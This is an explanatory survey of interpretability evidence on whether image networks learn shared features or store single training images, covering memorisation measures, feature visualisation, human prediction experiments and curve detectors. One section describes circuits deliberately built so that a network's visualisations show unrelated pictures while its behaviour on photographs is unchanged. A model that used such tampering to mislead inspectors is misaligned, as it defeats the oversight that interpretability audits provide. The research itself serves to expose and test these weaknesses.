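# Interpretability evidence on whether image networks learn shared features or store single examples

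## What a shared feature and a stored example would each look like inside a network

An image network is a program that takes in or produces pictures and learns its behaviour from example pictures instead of following rules written by a programmer. Interpretability research looks inside a trained network to find out how it arrives at its output. One basic question is whether image networks detect patterns that recur across many pictures, such as edges, ears and wheels, or store something like copies of individual training pictures and match new input against them. The answer matters for privacy and copying, because a network that stores single photographs may reveal a patient's scan or reproduce an artist's picture. It also determines whether an explanation of one part of the network will hold on new input, because a part that responds only to one photograph of an ear will not respond to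 new ears as a general ear detector would.

### Layers, units and activations

A digital photograph enters a network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The network passes them through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and a unit computes one number, its activation, from the output of the layer before. In many image networks the calculation is short:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b)$$

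Here the $x$'s are the inputs, training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and the maximum turns any negative result into zero. A unit "fires" when its activation is high. A unit is a single neuron in a fully connected layer and a channel in a convolutional layer. A channel applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, which produces a map of activations. Researchers often average the map to get one number per picture.

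A unit with this formula can detect a shared feature or store a single example. The weighted sum is large when the input resembles the pattern in the weights. If that pattern is a short boundary between dark and light, the unit fires on such an edge in any picture. If it is an entire training photograph, and $b$ is negative enough to cancel every weaker match, the unit fires only on that photograph. Beyond the first layer, the inputs are other units' activations instead of pixels, so viewing the weights as a picture is no longer enough to tell which of the two a unit is doing.

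Most of the evidence concerns three kinds of network. An image classifier trains on labelled photographs and outputs a score for each class in a fixed list. The ImageNet collection has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 thumbnails in 10 classes. A self-supervised encoder trains without labels and turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, for other programs to use. A common training method makes two altered copies of each photograph, such as one cropped and one recoloured, and adjusts the network's weights until both copies get nearly the same representation.

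An image generator produces new pictures. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network turns random numbers into pictures while a second learns to tell them from real photographs, and each improves by training against the other. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, then makes a new one by starting from noise and removing it step by step.

### The two definitions and the cases between them

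A shared feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's ear, that the network represents in the same way across many images, including images not used in training. A per-example memory is something in the network that is used for one training image (or its near copies) and little else.

Neither definition mentions single units, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. For the same reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of the field, treats a feature as a direction or other geometric structure in the activations of a whole layer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), writing about language models in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call any subspace of a layer's representation a feature and say that further evidence is needed to tell whether it means anything. The definition of a shared feature above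 is stricter, since it requires the same property to appear in new images.

Many possible units fall between an edge detector and a stored photograph. A unit for one class, such as lorries, is a narrow shared feature if it fires on lorries of different colours, from different angles and in different places. A unit for one person is also a shared feature if it fires on new photographs of that person. If it fires only on one press portrait that appears 500 times in the training set, it is a stored example. Near-duplicates of an image, such as crops, resized versions and recompressed files, count as the same image.

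Small patches are harder to classify as shared features or stored examples. A patch of brickwork that appears in thousands of photographs is a shared feature, while a patch that appears in only one photograph is a memory of part of that photograph. A network could in principle store many patches of the second kind without storing a whole picture.

### Why training accuracy cannot tell them apart

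A lookup table of the training images and a perfect detector of ears and wheels would both score 100% on those images, so training accuracy can't be used to tell them apart. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that ordinary networks can easily memorize their training labels. They replaced every CIFAR-10 label with one drawn at random, so that one frog might be labelled "ship" and the next "deer", and trained standard classifiers with unchanged settings. A small version of the Inception classifier, with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

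The result carried over to ImageNet, where a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels and then scored 0.11% on test images. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. Networks even fitted labels when the images were pure noise.

The experiment shows that these networks have room to memorise their whole training set, but not that they do so when the labels contain a pattern. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, compared the two situations by training 20 networks, each from different random starting weights, on each version of CIFAR-10. With true labels, the 20 networks gave similar predictions on unseen images. With random labels, they agreed on the training images but gave confident, conflicting predictions on unseen images.

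That disagreement also counts against the tidiest picture of a memorising network, in which it returns the label of the closest stored image. Twenty such lookups with a common measure of closeness would give common answers. Nor did the networks store each image independently of the rest. With the other training settings fixed, the number of passes through the data that a network needed to reach 95% training accuracy followed

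$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training images. It fell as the training set grew, even for random labels, whereas with separate entries in a table the size of the set should make no difference. Attri and Guth do not know the mechanism. Why networks with this much spare capacity do well on new images at all is also still in dispute: Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that the usual answer, a built-in preference for simple solutions, lacks a theorem linking that kind of simplicity to accuracy on new data.

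A further complication is that one network can contain both general and image-specific content. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) that even when all labels are random, the first layer's weights align with statistics common to all the images. In some settings, this speeds up later training on new images. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026), Ketha and Ramaswamy trained networks on partly shuffled labels and then applied probes, small classifiers that read a concept from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. In most cases, a probe on at least one layer classified held-out images more accurately than the network's own output. Some of the probes' accuracy doesn't come from training, since they also beat chance on untrained networks.

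In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on true ImageNet labels only. They also gave each training image an arbitrary label out of 100,000. A single added layer, taking the classifier's final activations as input, learned to predict about 70% of the arbitrary labels. The same layer failed on an untrained network, so training had made the images easier to tell apart. Becker and colleagues interpret this as memorisation, but it is weaker evidence for per-example memories in the sense above, because an unusual combination of shared features can also single out one image.

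### Leave-one-out memorisation

A sharper measure than training accuracy compares networks that had an image in their training set with networks that did not. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined it this way. Let $S$ be a training set of images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, let $A$ be the training procedure, and let $S^{\setminus i}$ be the same set without example $i$. Then

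$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

where $h$ is a trained network and the probabilities run over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. Suppose that 98 out of 100 networks label a photograph correctly when it is in the training set, and 20 out of 100 do so when it is not. Its score is 0.78, above the 0.5 that Feldman gives as an example threshold. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores near zero, because the other cats suffice.

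The average score over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy. The CIFAR-10 figures above therefore imply an average score of about 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones.

Computing the score directly for a set of 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained 2,000 ImageNet networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and for every image compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. About 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more, and many of these were atypical or mislabelled. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) applies the same definition to vision networks in scientific fields and reduces retraining by testing only the hardest 5% of images.

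Encoders and generators don't predict labels, so researchers replace label accuracy with another measure. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2024) uses the distance between an encoder's representations of two altered copies of the image. *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* (2021) measures how much more probable the image is under a generator when the training set includes it.

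All of these scores describe behaviour and don't locate anything inside the network. A network that memorises need not have a separate unit that fires only on each image. In one proof, Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer network that can fit any labels on $n$ distinct images. Every unit uses the same weighted sum, which places the images in order along a line. Unit $j$ has a threshold just below image $j$, so unit 1 fires on all $n$ images, unit 2 on all but the first, and unit $n$ on only the last. The output weights are then set one at a time, each chosen to give the next image in line its assigned label. This network only memorises, yet its average unit fires on about half the training set, and a search for units that fire on a single image would find only one.

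### Four tests, on an invented example

This example uses three units in an imaginary classifier. The training set contains five picture files, two of which show the same photograph. Four other pictures are held out.

| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: spaniel on a beach | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Training: spaniel on a sofa | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Training: the same sofa photograph, cropped | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
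| Training: tabby cat | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Training: lorry from the front | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Held out: spaniel in snow | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Held out: another spaniel, another sofa | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Held out: lorry from the side | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Held out: spaniel in the cab of a lorry | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

The simplest test is how many different images excite the unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, used an index of selectivity for classes, and Wang and colleagues adapted it to single training images:

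$$s = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's activation on the image that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean activation on all the others. A score of 0 means that every image activates the unit equally, and 1 means that only one image activates it. Over the five training files, unit A scores 0.33, unit B 0.63 and unit C 1.00. Unit C is a lorry detector, but it looks the most like a stored example because the training set has only one lorry. Unit B scores lower than unit C because it fires on two files, although both show the same photograph.

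Held-out images correct both mistakes. Units A and C fire on spaniels and lorries that they never met in training, and stay quiet where there are none; unit B hardly reacts to a different spaniel on a different sofa. (The lorry photograph would still count as memorised under Feldman's definition if networks trained without it failed on it. Dependence on one training image and response to one image are separate matters.)

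The held-out images have to be new. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found that 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, had duplicates in the training set, mostly near copies. A standard classifier's error rate was 2.9% on the test images with duplicates, against 26.1% on the whole test set. A memorised training image can also help the network label a test image that only resembles it. Feldman and Zhang identified 1,462 ImageNet test images, 2.92% of the total, whose chance of a correct label depended noticeably on a particular memorised training image, usually one that looked similar. A unit that passes on one held-out lorry should therefore also be tested on lorries of other makes, seen from other angles.

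A unit's responses alone don't show whether the network uses it. Ablation tests this by switching the unit off and measuring what the network can no longer do. If unit A represents spaniels, removing it should hurt the classification of spaniels in general, including new ones. Removing unit B should affect the sofa photograph and its crop and almost nothing else. Morcos and colleagues set increasing numbers of units to zero and found that networks trained on partly random labels lost their training accuracy sooner than networks trained on true ones. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) applies ablation to one image at a time, removing units until the image's predicted label changes. A null result is hard to interpret because other units may carry the same information, and a positive result covers only the images tested.

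The last test is whether the unit combines with others in new ways. No training picture shows a dog in a vehicle, but units A and C both fire on the spaniel in the lorry's cab, and a later layer could use the two together. Unit B contributes only to its own picture. Twenty features that can each be present or absent describe $2^{20}$, or about a million, different pictures, compared with twenty for twenty stored photographs. Stored patches complicate this test too, because a network could also combine fragments of single photographs in new arrangements. To rule that out, a researcher has to trace the fragments back to the training set and check whether each one recurs in many photographs or comes from just one.

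## Building images that excite a chosen unit

Viewing a unit's weights as a picture works only in the first layer, so researchers need other ways to find out what excites deeper units. Feature visualisation builds a new image that makes the chosen unit fire as strongly as possible. Researchers can also search existing images for the ones that make the unit fire most, called its top-activating images. A unit whose pictures show many kinds of fur looks like a detector of a shared feature, while one whose pictures all show the same dog on the same sofa looks like it has stored a single photograph. Experiments from 2020 onwards found that people learn less about a unit from such pictures than the pictures' clarity suggests.

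### From noise to a picture

Training adjusts a network's weights by calculating how a small change in each weight would change the output. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and does the same calculation for the pixels of an image. Starting from random noise, the program runs the image through the network, records the unit's activation, and works backwards through the layers to find the derivative of that activation with respect to each colour value in each pixel. It raises the values with positive derivatives, lowers those with negative ones, and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 of these steps for most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* (2017).

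Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, write the goal as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\,[\,a(x) - R(x)\,]$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on image $x$, and $R(x)$ is a penalty, called a regulariser, that is larger for images unlike natural photographs. Each step moves the image a small distance uphill, with $\eta$ setting the size of the step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla_x[\,a(x_t) - R(x_t)\,]$$

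The procedure works for a neuron at one position, the average over a whole channel, or the score of an output class. For classes, Olah and colleagues got better pictures by maximising the raw score than the final probability. The usual explanation is that a class's probability also rises when the scores of its rivals fall, so the procedure can raise the probability without adding much of the class to the image.

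### What the regularisers prevent

With no penalty, the procedure produces fine-grained noise that strongly excites the unit but is meaningless to people. Such images are related to adversarial examples, which are pictures with changes too slight for people to notice that make a classifier give a wrong answer. The noise seems to come partly from layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring ones, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the derivatives. Researchers have tried many ways to keep the image closer to a photograph. Some methods add a term to the formula, and others alter the image between steps.

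| Regulariser | What it does | What it prevents | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Smooths the image at every step | Fine-grained noise | Softens real edges too |
| Total variation | Penalises differences between neighbouring pixels | Fine-grained noise | Can suppress real fine detail, though edges survive better than under blur |
| Jitter, rotation, rescaling | Shifts, turns or resizes the image slightly at random before each step | Patterns that work only at one exact alignment of pixels | Leaves unnatural colours and repeated fragments |
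| Centre bias | Updates the middle of the image more than the edges | Repeated fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies | Favours one central object |
| Learned prior | Keeps the search among images that a model of real photographs finds likely | Images unlike any photograph | Mixes the model's contribution with the unit's |

Olah and colleagues randomly shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and resized it by up to 5%. They also changed the coordinates in which the program takes its steps, which slows the growth of fine detail.

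The choice of regulariser affects how well these images can distinguish a learned feature from a stored example. A learned prior gives the most realistic images, but a realistic dog may come from the prior instead of the unit. A generator used as the prior could even reproduce a photograph it has memorised. With a weak regulariser, more of the image comes from the unit, but the image is less like the inputs the network normally receives.

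### Top-activating images

Finding top-activating images requires no optimisation. The researcher runs a dataset through the network, records the unit's activation on each image, and looks at the images with the highest values. These are real photographs and vary more than optimised images do. The researcher can also look further down the ranking to see what excites the unit moderately.

The photographs that most activate a unit can be hard to interpret because they contain many things at once. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit that detects feathers. Its top images would mostly show birds, which also have beaks and claws and often have sky or greenery behind them. An optimised image should contain only what raises the activation, so in principle it separates the feathers from the rest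 of the bird.

The choice of dataset affects what a ranking can reveal about memory. Unit B in the invented example above had stored a photograph of a spaniel on a sofa. In a ranking of training images, that photograph and its crop would come first, which should make a researcher suspicious. If the researcher ranked held-out images instead, the top image would be a different spaniel on a different sofa. The unit would then look as if it had learned a shared feature, unless the researcher also checked its activation and saw that it hardly fired.

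### GoogLeNet, and the trouble with a single picture

Olah and colleagues made a picture for every channel of GoogLeNet (also known as Inception-V1), an ImageNet classifier with 6.8 million weights. Pictures for the earlier layers show textures, those for later layers show parts of objects, and those for layers near the output show more complex things, such as several types of ball. Textures and object parts recur across many photographs, so a network of shared features would produce this progression.

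A single picture can mislead about which feature a unit detects, as one channel in a middle layer shows (unit 143 of the layer called mixed4a). Its optimised image contains two eyes and edges that curve downwards, so a viewer might conclude that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. To test this, Olah and colleagues optimised several images together and added a term that rewards them for differing from one another:

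$$C = -\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_i)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_j)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_i)\rVert\;\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_j)\rVert}$$

Here $G_i$ is a table for image $i$ that records how strongly each pair of channels in a layer fires at the same positions. It captures the image's textures but not their layout. The fraction is 1 when two images' tables are proportional, so $C$ is highest when the images differ.

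With this term, some of the new images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but all of them showed fur. The photographs that activated the channel most also fit this pattern, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to excite the channel. The spoon is evidence against both the "dog head" reading and the idea that the channel stores a photograph of a dog.

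Pushing the generated images to differ from one another can add unrelated details, such as eyes, and can make the images differ in unnatural ways. But it also revealed a channel that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars, which no single image would have shown.

A year earlier, Nguyen and colleagues had started the optimisation from averaged training photographs instead of from noise, using an eight-layer ImageNet classifier based on AlexNet. To picture the output unit for bell peppers, they took the roughly 1,300 training photographs of that class and recorded the 4,096 activations each one produced in a late layer. They compressed each list of activations to two numbers, so that similar photographs lay close together on a map, and divided the map into ten clusters. They averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and used each average as a starting image.

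The ten results included a single red pepper on white, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green ones on the plant. For the class "grocery store", the method generated rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. For hidden units in the first two layers, it produced no noticeable variety. From the third layer on, the images for a single unit differed in rotation, pose and colour, and in later layers they showed different numbers and kinds of object. The 15 photographs that most activated one late unit, all from outside the training set, included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. A unit that stored one photograph would be unlikely to respond to such a varied set, although the images may have only blue water in common.

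An image built by starting from averaged training photographs might be a cleaned-up copy of one of them. Nguyen and colleagues considered this possibility and also tried starting from single photographs. A picture of ostriches became another with the same colours and general layout but a different number of birds, and a picture of a stuffed pepper became one of a whole pepper. If the ostrich unit had stored that particular photograph, departing from its details should have lowered the activation. This is only weak evidence against storage, because the regularisers also push the program to change the image.

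### The peak of a response and its range

Even when feature visualisation produces varied images, each shows a maximum of the unit's response, which reveals little about how widely the unit responds. For example, a first-layer unit computes $\max(0,\, w\cdot x + b)$. If the weights $w$ and every image $x$ have length 1, the match between them, $w\cdot x$, is greatest when the image equals $w$, whatever the value of $b$. But $b$ determines which other images excite the unit. With $b = 0$, it fires on every image whose match is above 0. With $b = -0.95$, it fires only when the match is above 0.95, which in practice means near copies of $w$. Feature visualisation produces the same image for both units, although the first responds to a broad range of images and the second could have memorised a single one.

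Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove a more general result. Suppose that a viewer knows which images excite a unit most and least, and knows the activation on each, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. Let $m$ be the midpoint of these two values and $h$ half the gap between them. The activation $f(x)$ on any other image $x$ must lie between the two extremes, so a viewer who guesses $m$ is never wrong by more than $h$:

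$$m - h \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; m + h$$

According to their theorem, no way of interpreting the two images guarantees a smaller error if the unit may compute any function that a neural network can. The proof uses two functions with the same extremes. Along a line of images from the least exciting to the most exciting, one function stays at its minimum until halfway and then climbs, while the other climbs at once and reaches its maximum by halfway. The viewer can't tell from the two extreme images which function the unit computes, so they can't say whether its activation at the midpoint is nearer the top or the bottom of the range.

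The argument also applies to a few top-activating images, but it concerns the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues do not determine how often ordinary training produces units that mislead in this way.

An optimised image shows that its content is enough to excite the unit. Such images usually produce much higher activations than any photograph does. If a patch of fur with no dog attached excites the unit, the unit doesn't need a whole stored photograph to fire. But the patch alone cannot show whether the fur is typical of many dogs or copied from one.

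### Whether people can predict a unit from its pictures

A more practical test is whether the pictures help people predict what a unit will do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants nine images that strongly excite a GoogLeNet channel and nine that excite it least. They also showed two photographs, one from near each end of the channel's range, and asked which excites the channel more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The eighteen reference images were either optimised with Olah and colleagues' method or photographs from ImageNet's validation set, on which the network had not trained.

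The ten participants in the first experiment were right 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with optimised images, and close to chance with no reference images. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with optimised images. In a second experiment, 23 participants were right 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with optimised images. With only one strongly exciting image as a reference, the scores fell to 73% for a photograph and about 65% for an optimised image. Participants' experience with image networks made no significant difference. It also made little difference whether the experimenters picked the channels at random or for their clear visualisations, so hand-picking does not explain the result.

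The 92% figure is more informative about sharing because it shows that the held-out photographs that excite a channel most have something visible in common, in both early and late layers. This fits shared features better than stored examples, but it does not rule out stored examples, because the held-out photographs closest to one stored photograph would also look alike. The experiment did not compare how strongly channels responded to training and held-out images. Borowski and colleagues also note that they tested only extreme activations.

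Many of the same researchers then tested the main advantage claimed for optimised images, that they isolate the cause of a unit's response. A viewer who knows whether a unit responds to a dog's eye or to its whole face should be able to predict how covering the eye changes the response. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly excite a GoogLeNet channel and made two versions of each, covering part of the image with a square of 90 by 90 pixels. In one version the square covered the area where it lowered the activation most, and in the other the area where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the version that excites the channel more. The study recruited 323 people online and split them into five groups, each of which saw a different type of reference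 image.

| Reference images | Online participants | Two of the experimenters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | 67% | 69% |
| Top-activating photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four optimised images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Participants did better with any type of reference image than with none, but the type made no significant difference for those online. Simple rules that ignore the unit did almost as well. Choosing the version that leaves the main object visible scored 63%, as did choosing the one whose square covers the plainer area. The experiment used only one network and one size and shape of square, and a square may cover the relevant detail badly. Even so, the results don't support the idea that people can tell from an optimised image what caused a unit's response. In the dog-head example,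 viewers needed several images and a set of photographs to change their explanation from heads to fur.

In the 2023 study, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested nine models and found that the newer and larger ones had units no easier for people to predict than those of GoogLeNet, the oldest. They reused the earlier task of choosing between two photographs. The largest model had 89 million weights, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every model.

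The same study measured how quickly understanding of a unit declines below its peak activation. For two models, the researchers drew the photographs in the question from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of from the very top. A photograph at that percentile still excites the unit strongly, since only about 12,800 photographs in ImageNet's training set excite it more. Scores dropped sharply with photographs as references and fell close to chance with optimised images. They dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy to predict at the peak were not reliably easy to predict below it.

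The researchers also checked whether the images that excited a unit most formed a separate group, which would have made the harder task unfair. They found a single distribution that tapered off smoothly. A unit that stored one photograph should respond far more strongly to that photograph and its copies than to any other image. The smooth taper is mild evidence against storage in those units, though a few isolated images among more than a million would be easy to miss.

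### A control with nearly uninformative images

A control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the scores. It repeated the 2023 task for two of the nine models but replaced the strongly exciting reference images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000), which carry almost no information about what excites the unit. If the task measured only understanding of the unit, scores should have fallen to 50%.

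| Model | Participants | Trials | Correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 2,480 | 60.0% | 58.1–62.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 46 | 1,840 | 53.6% | 51.3–55.9% |

Participants could still answer without knowing what the unit detects, by using the images that excite it least. If those images contain corn and so does one of the two photographs in the question, the other photograph is probably the answer.

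The effect also distorts comparisons between models because its size differs from one model to another. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. The order reverses when each model is compared with its own baseline, since ResNet-50 was about 23 points above and ViT-B/32 about 27. Colin and colleagues then compared six vision models using tasks that have no second photograph to eliminate.

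Elimination may also have raised the 92% and 82% scores in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, where three participants stressed how much the least exciting images had helped them. It cannot explain the 73% and 65% scores, because those participants saw only one strongly exciting image and no weak ones. The occlusion experiment also used no weak reference images, and it measured its own baseline of 60%. So people learn something from a unit's top images, but less than a score of 80% on the original task suggests.

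### Circuits that fake a visualisation

The people in these experiments were trying to interpret ordinary networks. Geirhos and colleagues asked whether someone could build a network whose visualisations have nothing to do with its behaviour on photographs. They began with GoogLeNet and a unit $F$ that responds to feathers, and built a new unit $A$ that also responds to feathers but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. The circuit needs a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts and a small added classifier $E$, which outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of feature visualisation. In symbols, with $k$ a large constant:

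$$B = \max(0,\; D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\; F - k(1-E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

On a photograph, the classifier outputs $E = 1$. The large constant then pushes $B$ to zero, so $A$ equals the feather unit $F$. During feature visualisation, $E = 0$ and $C$ is zero, so $A$ equals the doughnut unit $D$. The optimisation therefore follows the derivatives of $D$ and produces a picture of a doughnut. The classifier can easily separate the two cases because the optimisation starts from noise and never reaches anything like a photograph. It classified 99.49% of test images correctly.

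Geirhos and colleagues attached such a circuit to every unit in the last layer. ImageNet accuracy fell from 69.146% to 68.744%, while the visualisations showed whatever the researchers chose. In one version they wrote a picture of the Mona Lisa into the weights of an added unit, and the visualisation showed a distorted Mona Lisa. So even a recognisable copy of one picture in a visualisation would not prove that the network uses a stored picture to classify photographs.

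A second method, which needs no classifier, relies on the fact that optimised images usually excite units far more than photographs do. The researchers added units to another network, ResNet-50, with offsets so negative that the units stay inactive on all natural images and respond only at the extreme activations that feature visualisation reaches. Feature visualisation then produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units in one layer, while the network's accuracy did not change.

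Both methods require someone to tamper with the network, and an auditor who knows about a particular trick can easily detect it. The methods prove that a visualisation can completely misrepresent a unit's normal behaviour, but they do not show how inaccurate visualisations are in an untouched network.

### Whether optimised images and photographs take the same path

Geirhos and colleagues ran optimised images back through an unmodified GoogLeNet to compare the activations with those from photographs. If an optimised image of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should excite roughly the same units in the layers before the output as a photograph of a cat does. The researchers made ten optimised images for each of ten randomly chosen classes, using the output units because each has a known class. In every layer, they measured how similar the rank order of activations was for two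 images. They set the scale so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, optimised images scored close to 0, meaning that a cat photograph was about as similar to an optimised cat image as to a photograph of a pizza or an aeroplane. Similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, because two pictures of a cat can differ in their fine texture. But the gap persisted into middle layers that supposedly represent object parts, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes photographs.

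One limit on that conclusion is that optimised images are unlike anything in the training data, and any unfamiliar image might take an unusual path through the network. The researchers tested this with two other collections of photographs, a new sample of the ImageNet classes and a set of objects outside those classes. Photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other far more than optimised images resembled photographs, except in the last few layers. The experiment cannot show whether this is because unfamiliarity plays no role or because optimised images are much further from the training data than even the photographs of unknown objects.

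The check covers only the output units of one network. Other networks might give different results, and most of the claims about fur, curves and object parts concern hidden units. A visualisation could also pass the check and still mislead. If every cow in the training set stands on grass and a unit detects the grass, an optimised image of a realistic cow on grass would take the normal path but wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows.

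Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence such as the photographs that activate a unit most. Photographs pass the path check by definition, although another research group has shown that tampering with a network can change which ones activate a unit most. A hypothesis about a unit then needs to be tested on images at every level of activation, as researchers did when they studied curve detectors.

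## Three kinds of detector studied closely: curves, dog heads and named people

In 2020 and 2021, researchers at OpenAI used several independent methods to test what each of a few units detects. Some of the units respond to curves, some to dogs' heads and some to individual people. A curve detector is easy to accept as a shared feature because almost every photograph contains a curve, but a unit for one politician looks more like a stored example.

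### Photographs at every level of activation

The fifth layer of GoogLeNet, called mixed3b, contains ten units that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most to curves that face in a particular direction. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) uses them as a test case because they fall between features that most researchers accept, such as edges, and features that many doubt, such as ears and faces.

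The group did most of its manual work on unit 379, one of the ten. Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the optimisation also favoured images that differed from one another. The researchers also sampled photographs from the unit's whole range of activation, including some on which it did not fire, and ranked them by the weighted sum the unit computes before it sets negative results to zero. That sum averages about −200, and the unit fires in 11% of cases.

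| Weighted sum | What the photographs usually show |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves close to the unit's preferred shape and direction |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, broken or slightly off in direction |
| Near zero | Straight lines, no arcs at all, or curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, then sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. The four groups separated cleanly by activation.

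The sample contained equal numbers of images from each band of activation, which makes the unit appear to separate curves from other images more cleanly than it does in ordinary use. Activations become exponentially rarer as they get stronger. Across ImageNet, the unit seems to fire weakly or not at all on most of the images that Cammarata would have labelled as curves. The researchers attributed this at least partly to labelling errors. They did not estimate the share of all curves that the unit detects, because those errors would have dominated the result.

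To address the worry about weak activations, they weighted each activation level $a$ by its contribution to the unit's average output, $a \cdot p(a)$, where $p(a)$ is how often that level occurs. One activation of 500 then counts as much as fifty activations of 10. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output.

The researchers attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images, but that is a large share to explain this way. To support their explanation, they multiplied the previous layer's activations by the weights leading to unit 379 and built a picture from the result. The picture showed faint curves for many images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves. This check is partly circular, because the unit's main inputs are curve and line detectors, and a picture of their activity will tend to contain curves.

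### Drawn curves

Many of the photographs that most strongly activate unit 379 show clocks, so it could be detecting clocks rather than curves. It is hard to tell which from photographs, because a clock's round rim comes with hands and numerals. The researchers therefore drew curves by computer, varying the direction and radius separately, and also tried coloured curves and filled shapes.

Some of these simple drawings raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The drawings that activated it most had the same direction and curvature as its feature visualisation. Colour and brightness made little difference, and the unit responded to a wide range of radii.

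The unit's response to drawn arcs is strong evidence against a per-example memory. A drawn arc on a plain background was never in the training set and, taken as a whole, resembles no photograph in it. A unit that had stored one photograph would respond only weakly to the drawing, because the two would have little in common besides the arc. Each unit in this layer receives input from only part of the picture, so it could more plausibly have stored a small patch, such as a piece of one clock's rim. But then its response should drop when a drawing differs from the patch in colour, brightness or radius. The unit's response depended mainly on the bend and its direction, which thousands of photographs share. Even if the unit matched one particular clock at the start of training, it now meets the definition of a shared feature.

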